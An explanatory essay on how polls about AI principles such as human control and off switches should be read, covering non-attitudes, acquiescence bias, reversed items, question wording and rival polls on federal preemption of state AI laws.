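# Why AI principles poll well, and what surveys find when the costs are stated

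## What a poll on an AI principle measures

Surveys about artificial intelligence often ask people whether they share a broad aim for it, such as keeping it under human control or making it serve everyone. A question that names such an aim without mentioning a drawback or an alternative is a *principle item*. Eight or nine people in ten regularly agree with principle items, but it is much less clear what they would accept to achieve these aims.

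The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which the Associated Press runs with NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults between September 24 and 28, 2026 (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said this about protecting workers. In policy debates, "human control" means that people can oversee, overrule or shut down an AI system, but respondents may have had something vaguer in mind. Most also gave high ratings to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About half gave high ratings to innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

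Those shares add up to well over 300%, which is possible only because people could rate several aims highly, or all of them. Pollsters usually present such a list as a grid. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey on other subjects from the same summer, respondents rated each row of a grid separately. The rows came in random order, and half the sample saw the answer options reversed. Randomizing the order keeps the first row from getting an unfair advantage, but respondents still don't have to choose between rows.

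The ratings do give some information about which aim respondents put first. With human control at 80% and innovation at 50%, at least 30% of respondents must have rated control highly and innovation lower, so they put control first. But at least another 30%, and possibly as many as 50%, must have rated both highly. The poll doesn't show which aim these people would keep if they had to drop one, or how much innovation anyone in either group would trade for a given amount of control.

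Much of the political argument is about whether to slow AI down for the sake of human control. President Trump has resisted slowing it down, arguing that China would gain an advantage. A respondent could agree with him and still rate human control "extremely important", so that rating doesn't show where they stand on the trade-off.

People who quote poll figures often confuse support, importance, intensity and priority. *Support* is whether a person is for or against a rule. *Importance* is how much the person thinks the matter counts, and someone can support a rule while hardly caring about it. *Intensity* is how strongly a person holds the view, and *priority* is which aim the person puts first when two conflict. The AP-NORC item measures how important people think a principle is for the government's approach to AI, which may differ from how important it is to their vote.

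A Fox News poll from May 2026 shows the other two, intensity and priority. Nearly eight in ten registered voters called it urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, splits that figure into 40% who said "extremely" and 37% who said "very", a difference in intensity that the combined figure hides. Most voters in the same poll also gave a priority, saying that protecting the public interest should come ahead of promoting innovation. Their answers don't show how much innovation they would give up before changing their minds.

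### Who answers, and how far chance can move the figure

AP-NORC used a *probability sample*, which researchers draw at random so that each member of the population has a known chance of selection. NORC recruits its panel from randomly chosen households and can reach about 97% of them, according to AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026). It then weights the answers so that the sample matches the adult population on age, gender, region, race, education and 2024 presidential vote. In that July wave, it also removed interviews in which someone gave identical answers throughout every grid. An *opt-in panel* is made up of people who signed up to take surveys. For *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults from several opt-in panels, whose suppliers included Cint, Dynata and Prodege. Weighting can make such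 a sample resemble the country on the traits in the weights, but it can't guarantee that people who sign up for online surveys feel about technology the way everyone else does.

The *margin of error* covers only the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample of n people it is at most 0.98/√n at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 2.1 percentage points for 2,140 people. Weighting makes it wider, by the square root of a number that statisticians call the design effect. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for instance, 1,330 adults and a design effect of 1.68 give a margin of about 3.5 points where the simple formula gives 2.7. AP-NORC reports 2.9 points, which implies a design effect of roughly 1.9. (The Maryland survey states a margin of 3.0 points too, although no random draw from the population stands behind it.)

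So chance does not explain the eight-in-ten result, or the gap of about thirty points between human control and innovation. But the margin of error does not account for the effect of question wording. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed the survey literature for the Centre for the Governance of AI in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* and found general support for careful management and regulation. They also warn that results depend heavily on how a survey frames its questions, whom it samples and when.

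### A value and a cost

A simple model helps show what a survey question about a principle can and can't reveal. Suppose each person attaches a value *v* to the principle, positive if they want it and negative if they would rather do without it. When the principle is free, they endorse it if *v* is above zero. When it has a cost *c*, they endorse it only if *v* exceeds *c*. Value and cost can be measured in any shared unit, such as dollars, months of delay, or points of economic growth.

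Suppose *v* follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Then 84% of people endorse the principle at no cost, 79% at a cost of 0.2, and 50% at a cost of 1, which is what the principle is worth to the average person.

In general, if the mean is μ and the standard deviation is σ, the share who endorse is Φ((μ − c)/σ), where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. Set the cost to zero and only the ratio μ/σ is left. Every population with the same ratio produces the same headline, however much or little its members care. Here are three of them:

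| Mean of *v* | Standard deviation of *v* | Endorse at no cost | Endorse at a cost of 0.2 | Endorse at a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 84% | 83% | 79% |
| 1 | 1 | 84% | 79% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 84% | 50% | under 1% |

At a cost of 1, support would barely fall in the first public, while nearly all supporters in the third would abandon the principle. A question that states no cost can't tell these publics apart, so someone who dismisses the 84% as empty is guessing just as much as someone who treats it as a mandate. A second question that states a cost would distinguish all three.

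The model simplifies how people answer real questions. A person probably needs a *v* more than slightly above zero to call something "very important", and how much more will vary from person to person. Respondents may also consider drawbacks that the question leaves out. Someone who has heard the argument about China may take it into account even when the question never mentions China, so their answer already reflects some of the drawbacks. The percentage doesn't show how many people did this.

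### Answers from people without a view

The model also takes for granted that everyone has a *v*. Survey researchers have doubted this for sixty years.

The classic evidence is in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), by the political scientist Philip Converse. He used a survey that put the same policy questions to the same Americans several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, when 50% would have done so by chance. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their second answers should have predicted their third better than their first answers did, but the second answers were no better a predictor. Converse concluded that the public divides into a hard core with fixed opinions and a remainder who answer at random. Later writers call these random answers *non-attitudes*.

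Converse's figures give a rough estimate of how many people held firm opinions. If a share *s* of people always give the same answer and everyone else picks a side at random, then *s* + (1 − *s*)/2 of people will choose the same side twice. Setting that equal to thirteen in twenty makes *s* 30%. This is only an illustration, because the two-group model fitted almost perfectly on just one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electrical power, and less well on the others. On that one question, Converse put the group with real opinions at under 20% of the electorate.

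Critics replied that people whose answers change may still have real opinions. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* (1974) reanalyzed the same interviews and rejected the idea that only 20 to 30 percent of Americans had true attitudes, since a person with a real attitude can still give somewhat different answers on different days. In 1975, Christopher Achen argued that the questions were vague and the underlying opinions were stable. Converse had already considered a version of this objection. He found that people who had shown unprompted concern about an issue gave much steadier answers to the same questions. If the questions were the problem, these people's answers should have been unsteady too.

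The dispute has not ended. In *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) averaged several questions together to reduce measurement error, then split people by whether they knew where the parties or candidates stood. In an American panel from 1972 to 1976, people who placed the presidential candidates correctly on all four economic issues had very stable views, with a correlation of 0.88 between their scores four years apart. Among those who got all four wrong, the correlation was 0.36. Freeder, Lenz and Turney conclude that only about 20% to 40% of US citizens hold stable views on many policy issues. *Measurement error when surveying issue positions* is more favorable to polls, estimating that 76% of the variation in answers to issue questions is valid and 23% is random error. But an answer can be a valid measure of what someone thinks about a principle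 stated without trade-offs and still provide no information about *c*.

If Freeder and colleagues are right, support for human control is hard to interpret. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans rated it highly, so a respondent who wanted to follow a party line would have had little to follow. The agreement may be deep, or it may be that few people have yet heard a politician they trust argue the other side.

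Non-attitudes can't explain the eight in ten if they are random, like the coin tosses Converse described. On a five-step importance scale, someone answering at random picks one of the top two steps 40% of the time, so random answers pull a figure of 80% down. Even if every other respondent chose one of the top two steps, no more than a third of the sample could have answered at random. For non-attitudes to explain the result, most people without a real opinion would have to lean toward the top of the scale.

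In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) propose that most people have no ready-made opinion on most issues, but hold considerations on both sides and answer from the few that a question brings to mind. This explains why, on two questions about relations with Russia and the level of government services, only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer six months later. It also explains why context matters so much. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to admit communist reporters to the United States. The figure was 73% when interviewers first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters, because that question had made people think about fairness.

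On this account, people answer a principle item sincerely, based on what it brings to mind. An item about keeping AI under human control mostly reminds people of reasons to want control, and nothing in the wording prompts them to think of drawbacks such as slower products, higher prices or a Chinese lead. Some people also tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content (*acquiescence bias*), although this applies to agree/disagree statements more than to an importance scale like AP-NORC's.

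We can add this to the model as a term *b*, the push that the format gives toward a favorable answer. A person then endorses a principle with no stated cost when *v* + *b* is above zero. How much the format raises support (*b*) and how much a stated cost lowers it (*c*) are separate questions. Suppose *v* has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the format adds 0.5. The poll would show 84% support. A neutral format would show 69%, or 31% with a stated cost of 1.

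## Agree/disagree questions and the habit of saying yes

Many polls on AI principles ask people whether they agree with a statement. This format is prone to acquiescence bias, the habit of saying yes, which is one source of the push *b* in the model above. The psychologist Jon Krosnick put the typical effect at around 10% in 1999, according to *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which reviews the research on human respondents as well as studying chatbots. An effect of that size could matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on how many people really hold the view.

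### Why people say yes

Some people may agree with a survey statement out of politeness, because disagreeing can feel like contradicting whoever wrote it. Others may agree because they are putting little effort into answering. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a critique of how AI researchers use surveys, lists distraction and a lack of interest in the outcome among the possible causes.

Krosnick also described a subtler process, in which people tend to first search their memory for reasons a statement might be true. A careful respondent then looks for reasons it might be false, but a tired or hurried one stops after the first search and agrees. This fits Zaller and Feldman's theory that people answer from the few considerations a question brings to mind. So if two people with the same mixed feelings were given opposite statements, each could sincerely agree with the one they read.

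These explanations predict different things. If people agree out of politeness to an interviewer, the bias should disappear in online surveys, which have no interviewer. If they agree because they put in little effort, it should be worse among people who rush through surveys for the payment. If they agree because they search their memory for only one side of the question, it should be worse on unfamiliar subjects.

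### Reversing the statement

Researchers measure the bias by writing a *reversed item*, a second version of the statement with the opposite meaning, and giving each version to a random half of the sample. If 70% of one half agree that a law is fair, about 70% of the other half should disagree that it is not fair. When fewer do, some people must be agreeing with whichever version they get.

Earlier researchers had found that Americans with less education were more authoritarian, but they used a scale on which agreement always counted as authoritarian. *The American Voter* (1960), which Philip Converse wrote with three colleagues, showed that the apparent link came entirely from less educated people agreeing more often.

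In a 2023 article in *Political Analysis*, the political scientists Seth Hill and Molly Roberts applied the method to 53 questions about political facts, rumors and conspiracy theories, using six surveys in the United States and China. Each respondent got a random mix of original and reversed versions. On all but one of the questions, more people endorsed a claim when that meant agreeing with the original than when it meant disagreeing with the reversed version. The gap could be large. When they asked whether the FBI director had alerted Congress to new Hillary Clinton emails on a particular date in 2016, 64% endorsed the original claim, but only 22% rejected the reversed one.

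Hill and Roberts checked whether the bias arose because the reversed versions weren't true opposites. In 35 questions, the reversal did little more than add or remove the word "not". The average bias on these was 8.9 percentage points, slightly higher than the 7.3 points on the remaining questions, so loose rewording doesn't explain it. Paying people for correct answers did not remove the bias either. The bias was larger in China, where many of the questions concerned American events, as the memory-search explanation predicts. Respondents took these surveys online, so politeness to an interviewer can't fully explain the bias.

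One of the questions closely resembles an AI principle item because it states an ideal that few people would openly reject. Eighty percent agreed that "presidential candidates should accept the outcome of elections even if they narrowly lose". When the statement was reversed to say that candidates need not accept the outcome, only 52% disagreed. Part of that 28-point gap may come from the awkwardness of disagreeing with "need not". Still, the gap suggests that yes-saying affects more than questions about obscure facts.

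### A coding error and a low-quality panel

Hill and Roberts also reported that the bias was stronger among less educated people, as *The American Voter* would suggest. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) reanalyzed the data and found a mistake. The survey firm had recorded the education level of 14 of the 2,055 respondents in one survey as −3105, its code for "none of the above". The original analysis treated −3105 as a real value on an eight-level numeric scale, so those 14 people had a huge influence on the result. Without them, the relationship reversed, and people who reported a postgraduate degree showed the most bias. Hill and Roberts promptly published a correction.

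Cruz and his colleagues suspected that the sample had produced this odd new result. People who lie about having a postgraduate degree to qualify for paid surveys may also click "true" without reading. In August 2025 they repeated the experiment with 2,193 people on the original platform, Lucid (bought by Cint in 2021), and 3,036 people on a higher-quality panel, Bovitz–Forthright.

The gap between the two versions averaged 14.7 points in the original data, 11.7 on the Cint platform, and only 4.9 on Bovitz. The gap had no relationship with education on Bovitz, but the odd pattern by education reappeared on Cint. There, the wording of a question about the rumor that immigrants were eating pets in Springfield, Ohio, shifted answers by nearly 25 points among people claiming a postgraduate degree.

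Cruz and colleagues also tested whether educated people were deferring to the researchers on details they only half remembered. Scores on a short political knowledge quiz were unrelated to the bias, and so was the wording of the Springfield question on the Bovitz panel, although the rumor was recent and famous. They conclude that careless and fraudulent answers created the link with education. A weaker link persisted even among Cint respondents who passed every attention check, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading.

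Much of the bias on cheap panels seems to come from respondents who make little effort. But 4.9 points of bias remained on the better panel, which suggests that some fairly conscientious people also tend to say yes.

### Replacing "agree" with the actual options

Another way to look for the bias is to replace "agree" with a list of possible positions. The British polling company YouGov gave three random groups different versions of a question about whether the government was doing enough to help the people of Ukraine. In the group asked "do you agree" that the government was not doing enough, 22% agreed. Adding "or disagree" made no real difference (24%). In the third group, which could answer that the government was doing too little, too much or about the right amount, only 17% chose "too little".

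The drop of five to seven points is consistent with acquiescence bias, as YouGov concludes, but the third version also added a middle option. Someone who mildly agreed that Britain could do more might have chosen "about the right amount" instead. The experiment can't separate these two effects, so the bias may account for less than the full drop.

### Correcting for yes-saying

With a reversed item, a little algebra can separate yes-saying from real support. Suppose a share *a* of respondents agree with whatever they read. Of everyone else, a share *s* support the original statement and the rest oppose it. Then the shares who agree are:

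- original statement: *P* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*s*
- reversed statement: *R* = *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*)

Adding these gives *P* + *R* = 1 + *a*. Without yes-sayers, the two agree rates would sum to 100%, so any excess is the share who always agree. Real support among everyone else is then *s* = (*P* − *a*)/(1 − *a*).

In the same equations, yes-saying inflates a result by *P* − *s* = *a*(1 − *s*), which is large when few people hold a view and small when most do. It can therefore double the apparent following of a conspiracy theory but has much less effect on a popular principle. If 17% of respondents in YouGov's experiment really thought the government was doing too little, only 6% to 8% would have to be people who always agree to produce the 22% and 24%. The same yes-sayers would raise support for a principle from 82% by less than two points, because most of them would support it anyway.

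### Three statements about controlling AI

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely American voters that the AI Policy Institute conducted on June 10 and 11, 2026. The institute designed the questionnaire and recruited respondents from opt-in panels through Cint Exchange, a marketplace run by the company that owns the weaker panel in Cruz's experiment. It gave less weight to people who failed attention checks and states a margin of error of 4.2 points.

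Most of the policy questions were forced choices, but the three on human control asked people to agree or disagree. The exact wordings are in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026):

- 86% agreed that there should be a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, 6% disagreed and 9% were not sure.
- 84% agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of increasingly powerful AI and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. Seven percent disagreed.
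- 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. Eight percent disagreed.

Agreement favors more control in all three, so anyone who agrees out of habit counts as a supporter of control. The question included the words "agree or disagree", but that balanced phrasing made no difference in YouGov's experiment. The institute also points out that it had YouGov repeat a set of its questions in 2023 with identical wording, and got similar results. That is some reassurance about the panel, but repeating the wording would also repeat much of any bias it causes.

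The institute did not ask reversed versions of its questions, so the correction requires a hypothetical figure. Suppose that 30% had agreed with a statement that there should not be a guaranteed off switch. Added to the published 86%, that makes 116%, which gives an *a* of 16% and an *s* of 83%. Support among people who don't automatically agree would then be only three points below the published figure.

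The simple formula does not account for people who are unsure. If they would be unsure about either version, only the 6% who disagreed with the off switch should agree with the reversed statement. A reversed rate of 30% would then mean that 24% always agree, and support among the rest would be 82%. This raises the estimated number of yes-sayers by half but barely changes the estimate of support.

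The table applies the formula with more realistic rates of yes-saying. The first two rates are the average gaps that Cruz and colleagues measured on their two panels. Under this model, that gap is a direct estimate of *a*. The last two are the gaps on Hill and Roberts's questions about losing candidates and the FBI director.

| Share who always agree | Off switch | Congress should act | Wait until controllable |
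|---|---|---|---|
| None (as published) | 86% | 84% | 82% |
| 5% (better panel) | 85% | 83% | 81% |
| 12% (Cint platform) | 84% | 82% | 80% |
| 28% (losing candidates) | 81% | 78% | 75% |
| 42% (FBI director) | 76% | 72% | 69% |

If real support for the off switch were only 50%, the reversed statement would also have drawn 86% agreement, and 72% of voters would have to agree with whatever statement they were given. No experiment described here found a rate close to that. Acquiescence bias probably inflates these majorities, but they would very likely still be majorities without it.

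These estimates leave out the yes-sayers' own opinions, which nobody knows. In the worst case, where all of them oppose an off switch, support across the whole sample would be 74% if 12% always agree and 58% if 28% do. It would fall below half only if more than 36% always agreed, and it seems far-fetched that they would all be opponents.

Hill and Roberts recommend correcting by averaging the share who endorse the original statement and the share who reject the reversed one instead. In the invented example, those shares are 86% and 70%, so the corrected figure is 78%. This is lower than the formula's 83% because averaging counts yes-sayers as evenly divided on the issue, while the formula leaves them out. Neither approach is obviously right. On the question about losing candidates, averaging would reduce support from 80% to 66%, a large drop that still leaves a majority.

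### AI surveys with reversed items

At least one AI survey has asked the same people to rate a statement and its reverse. For *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (2023), Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis surveyed 1,099 American adults recruited through Ipsos, Dynata and other panels. Respondents rated their agreement with "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and with a version that replaced "support" with "oppose". *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports average ratings of 4.90 for "support" and 3.40 for "oppose", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

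If everyone had given mirror-image answers, the averages would have summed to 8. They sum to 8.30, an excess too large to be chance with more than a thousand respondents. Reversing the second average gives 4.60 for support, and the midpoint between that and 4.90 gives a corrected figure of about 4.75. Yes-saying therefore accounts for about a sixth of the distance between the published 4.90 and the neutral point of 4.

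The excess also gives a rough estimate of how many people always agree. They would make up 5% of the sample if they chose "strongly agree" both times, and 15% if they chose only "somewhat agree". This is close to the range in the experiments on political rumors, although the subject is different.

The true figure could be higher, for three reasons. The same people answered both questions, so anyone who noticed the pair could have made their answers consistent. Some people with no view might also have disagreed with both statements, which would cancel out some of the yes-saying. And the pair concerns regulation that slows AI down, which is more contested than an off switch. A direct test would give a random half of the sample the reverse of a human-control statement, but no published poll appears to have done this.

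Psychologists who measure general attitudes toward AI do mix positive and negative statements. The ATTARI-12 scale, which *Hybrid Panels* (2026) reprints in German, includes a statement that AI will make the world better and another that it has more disadvantages than advantages. Combining the answers into one score cancels out much of the yes-saying. But a person could consistently accept both of these statements or reject both, so they can't be used in the formula as a statement and its reversal.

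Mixing positive and negative statements doesn't always help, either. The General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale has 12 positive items and 8 negative ones. *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* explains that the scale's creators advise against combining them into a single total. With separate scores, someone who habitually agrees looks both unusually enthusiastic about AI and unusually worried about it.

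### What pollsters can do instead

Random reversal is the most direct remedy, but it requires a large sample. If the AI Policy Institute had given each version to half of its 1,007 voters, the estimate of 16% yes-sayers would have had a margin of error of about 7 points, allowing for weighting. The correction also assumes people are equally prone to agree with both versions. Hill and Roberts didn't test this assumption, and they advise researchers to publish the results for each version separately as well as combined.

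Some AI statements are also hard to reverse. The opposite of "there should be an off switch" could be that there *should not* be one or that there *need not* be one, and someone who is indifferent might reject the first and accept the second. The statement about Congress makes two claims, that the risk is serious and that Congress should deal with it. A voter who accepts the risk but wants companies to handle it would have no good way to answer the statement or its reverse.

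Pollsters can instead use *item-specific* answers, which name the possible positions, as YouGov did with "too little", "too much" and "about the right amount". With these answers, as with AP-NORC's importance scale, people have no statement to agree with, but the pollster has to decide whether to offer a middle answer.

A *balanced pair* shows both positions and asks which is closer to the respondent's view. The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, uses this format for factual claims. It asks which of two opposite statements is more likely to be true, then how confident the respondent is. Cruz and colleagues prefer this format in most cases. Hill and Roberts are more cautious, having tried a multiple-choice format and found no evidence that it worked better than their own method.

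A pollster who asks about a policy by offering a pair of opposing statements has to decide what the opposing statement says. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, used both the agree/disagree and paired formats with the same 1,004 likely voters in February 2026. In FLI's *AI Principles* (2026), 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI and 4% disagreed. In a balanced pair earlier in the survey, 77% chose a statement that AI must stay under human control, and 11% chose one saying that it should run more independently. But the second statement also included the claim that mandatory oversight slows progress and blocks useful systems, so the lower support for human control in the pair may come from that claim as well as from removing the chance to simply agree.

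## Wording, offered reasons and answer options

A reason given in the question, like the claim about slower progress in the Future of Life Institute's balanced pair, can change people's answers even if nobody says yes out of habit. Answers also depend on the options offered and on what respondents take "AI" or "regulation" to mean.

### Questions that give a reason

YouGov ran a *split-ballot experiment* on whether the UK should leave the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that lets people challenge governments in an international court. In this kind of experiment, random groups get different wordings. One group saw a statement that the UK should leave so that it could better control who enters the country. Another saw a statement that it should remain so that everyone would have legal protection of their rights. A third group got no reason and chose between withdrawing and staying.

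| Wording | Leave | Stay | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to leave | 38% | 41% | 21% |
| Reason to stay | 21% | 61% | 18% |
| No reason | 20% | 48% | 32% |

Net support for leaving was therefore −3, −40 or −28, depending on the question. Hardly anyone who wanted to leave seems to have switched when given the reason to stay, since 21% chose leaving with it and 20% without it. The extra support for staying came almost entirely from people who would otherwise have picked neither side. When the question gave a reason to leave, the extra support for leaving came both from undecided people and from people who would otherwise have chosen to stay.

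The two statements with reasons also asked people to agree or disagree, so yes-saying probably contributed. While 38% agreed with leaving, only 21% disagreed with staying, a gap of 17 points. The share who agreed with staying was 20 points higher than the share who disagreed with leaving. In Cruz and colleagues' experiments, where the statements gave no reasons, such gaps averaged 5 points on the better panel and 12 on the weaker one. If yes-saying was about as common here, the reasons account for the remaining 5 to 15 points.

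An older experiment on AI found much less movement. In April 2023, shortly after an open letter called for a six-month pause on developing some large AI systems, YouGov asked each of 1,000 adult US citizens one of three questions about a pause. With no arguments given, 57% supported it and 22% opposed it. The second version cited the letter's more than 1,000 signatories and their fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", and support was 61%. The third also mentioned critics who thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with enormous benefits, and support was 60%. Net support varied by only 7 points across the three versions, compared with 37 for the Convention.

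With about 330 people in each group, chance alone could produce a difference of about 7 points between two groups. The test could have detected an effect as large as the Convention's, but it could easily have missed a 4- or 5-point effect.

The design of the two tests probably explains more of the difference in their results than the strength of people's opinions does. YouGov describes the Convention as a complicated issue on which the average person has no strong opinion. But a pause on AI was also a new idea in 2023, and about a fifth of each group took no side, so weak opinions can't be the whole explanation. The pause questions all used "support or oppose", so yes-saying could not add to the effect of the reasons. None of them gave only a reason against a pause. All three groups had also already answered questions about whether AI and eight other threats might end humanity, which would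 have reminded even the first group of a reason to pause.

The preceding questions or the timing may have affected support more than the wording did. On April 3, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults the version citing the letter, and 69% supported a pause. About a week later, 61% supported one when asked the same question. That 8-point drop is larger than any difference between the three wordings. The earlier poll was closer to the letter's release, asked different questions first and included non-citizens, and any of these could have contributed to the drop.

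These results are also a poor guide to how people would answer a pause question now. The share of Americans who have heard a lot about AI rose from 33% in 2023 to 48% in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). People who have heard more may be harder to sway, or they may know more arguments that a question could remind them of.

### Middle answers and missing answers

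*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five probability-sample surveys of American opinion on AI to see how much the answer options matter. The largest contrast is between the Pew Research Center and Quinnipiac University surveys. In June, Pew (2026) asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Nine percent were more excited, 52% were more concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. In March, Quinnipiac found that 34% expected AI to do more good and 55% expected more harm, leaving only about a tenth on neither side.

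Negative views led positive ones in all five surveys, so that result doesn't depend on any single wording. But the size of the lead does depend on wording. It was nearly six to one in Pew's survey and less than two to one in Quinnipiac's. If the middle answer were the only difference between the two, removing it from Pew's question would have moved about 25 of its 37 points to the positive side and only 3 to the negative side. But the questions also differ in other ways, since a person can expect AI to do some good without being excited about it.

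The name of the middle answer also seems to matter. When the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters in the same month whether they were excited or concerned, 19% chose "totally neutral", about half as many as chose Pew's "equally concerned and excited". Someone with high hopes and serious fears fits Pew's description but is hardly neutral. (The samples differ as well, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.)

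Pew's changes to the wording of its question probably didn't distort the trend in concern about AI. As Roser notes, the 2021 question included a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". Pew had dropped both by December 2022, yet the share of respondents who were more concerned than excited hardly moved, from 37% to 38%. It rose to 52% by the summer of 2023 with no further change in the question.

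Leaving out an answer option can distort results as much as adding one. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the federal government or state governments should take the lead on regulating AI. Fifty-two percent chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and 33% weren't sure. A December 2025 Fox News poll also offered the tech industry, which 28% chose, while 26% chose the states, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In May 2026 another Fox News poll asked how much responsibility each should have, and 39% said state governments should have a great deal. Support for a state role could be reported as 15%, 26% or 39%, depending on the poll.

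### What "AI" and "regulation" bring to mind

People who answer the same question may be thinking of different technologies. When Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, 7% images and videos, and 6% generative AI or language models. In an earlier YouGov poll that offered a list of ten technologies, the most common choice was robotic automation, at 20%, while 13% chose text-generation tools. One respondent might therefore take keeping AI "under human control" to mean checking a chatbot's work, and another might take it to mean stopping a rogue robot. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) approached the problem by asking Americans for metaphors for AI, and collected more than 12,000 over a year.

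*What Do People Really Think About AI?*, from the newsletter Second Raven, examined whether people's answers about AI vary with the effects they have in mind. In October 2025, the newsletter asked 500 American adults whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, a question from the polling company Ipsos. Half agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been thinking about. Among those who had considered only effects on individuals, such as saving time at work, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had considered effects on society, such as lost jobs, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

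Second Raven concludes that what people had in mind entirely determined their answers. That goes too far, because respondents weren't assigned to think about themselves or about society. People who already disliked AI may have been more likely to mention its effects on society when the interviewer asked them to explain. An experiment could settle this by mentioning personal uses to one random group and social effects to another. Still, the finding offers a plausible reason why Ipsos found Americans evenly split in 2025 (42% to 41%) while Pew found five times as many concerned as excited. Ipsos asked about "products and services", which probably makes people think of things they use.

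Responses to the word "regulation" also depend on what is being regulated. *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports a survey of 2,257 likely voters by Demand Progress, an advocacy group that opposes blocking state AI laws. Sixty-eight percent worried more that the government would regulate AI too little, and 21% that it would regulate AI too much. The same voters split almost evenly on regulation of business in general, with 45% worried about too much and 44% about too little. Among Republicans, 62% worried about too little regulation of AI, while 61% worried about too much regulation of business. The AI question followed two about the power and trustworthiness of tech companies, which may have widened the gap. Even so, many Republicans who dislike regulation in general do not extend that view to AI.

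### Eight questions about oversight

In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions. The institute argues from this that support "persists across question framings".

| What the question offered | For oversight | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safeguards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| A bill requiring safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |
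| A focus on safety review, or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| Required review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led standards, or company-led ones | 62% | 24% |
| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% |

These questions describe policies that differ in who does the checking, whether companies have a choice, and what the alternative is. The AI Policy Institute mentions split-sample experiments when describing its methods, but its published results don't give separate group sizes for these eight questions. Even if different groups answered them, a difference in support could come from the policy as easily as from the wording.

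In the survey, 71% of voters supported a bill requiring companies to test their models, while 59% supported testing by government experts. Both questions included a warning that the policy could slow AI development and give the government too much power. Voters may trust government testers less, or they may have reacted to the first question's mention of preventing "large-scale harm", but the survey can't separate these explanations.

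Two questions about formal safety review come closest to being the same question in different words. Sixty-five percent supported it after reading arguments for and against, and 68% preferred it to light-touch oversight. The three-point difference suggests that wording had little effect, but the same people appear to have answered both questions within a few minutes and may have wanted to be consistent. The first of the eight questions also mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, so respondents had those dangers in mind when they answered the rest.

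Oversight won by at least five to two on every question, even though each one gave the other side's position or its main argument, so the majority doesn't depend on a single question. The results don't show how far a change of wording could move support for any one policy. A shift of 18 points, the largest in the Convention experiment, would cut the lowest result to 41% but leave the highest at 60%. A shift that large seems unlikely for the questions that already included arguments from both sides. The range also depends on which questions the institute included. In the same survey, 55% supported working with other countries on shared safety standards, which is below the lowest result in the range.

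### Rival polls on blocking state laws

The choice of questions matters most when the organization paying for a poll wants a particular result. In November 2025, as Congress considered adding *preemption* (a federal ban on states making or enforcing their own AI laws) to a military spending bill, groups on both sides published polls.

TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) surveyed 1,978 registered voters for a network of tech executives that wants a single national policy. Demand Progress and the Institute for Family Studies, whose *Poll* YouGov conducted, were on the other side. YouGov (2025) also asked 14,928 adults its own question on November 26.

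| Poll | What the question asked about | Federal side | State side | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | "A single national development policy" or "50 individual states mandating their own" | 71% | 29% | not offered |
| Demand Progress | Whether states should "be allowed to make their own laws" on AI | 35% | 52% | 12% |
| Institute for Family Studies | Adding a provision to a military spending bill to "block states from regulating" AI | 19% | 57% | 24% |
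| YouGov | The federal government "blocking states from passing their own laws" on AI | 34% | 36% | 30% |

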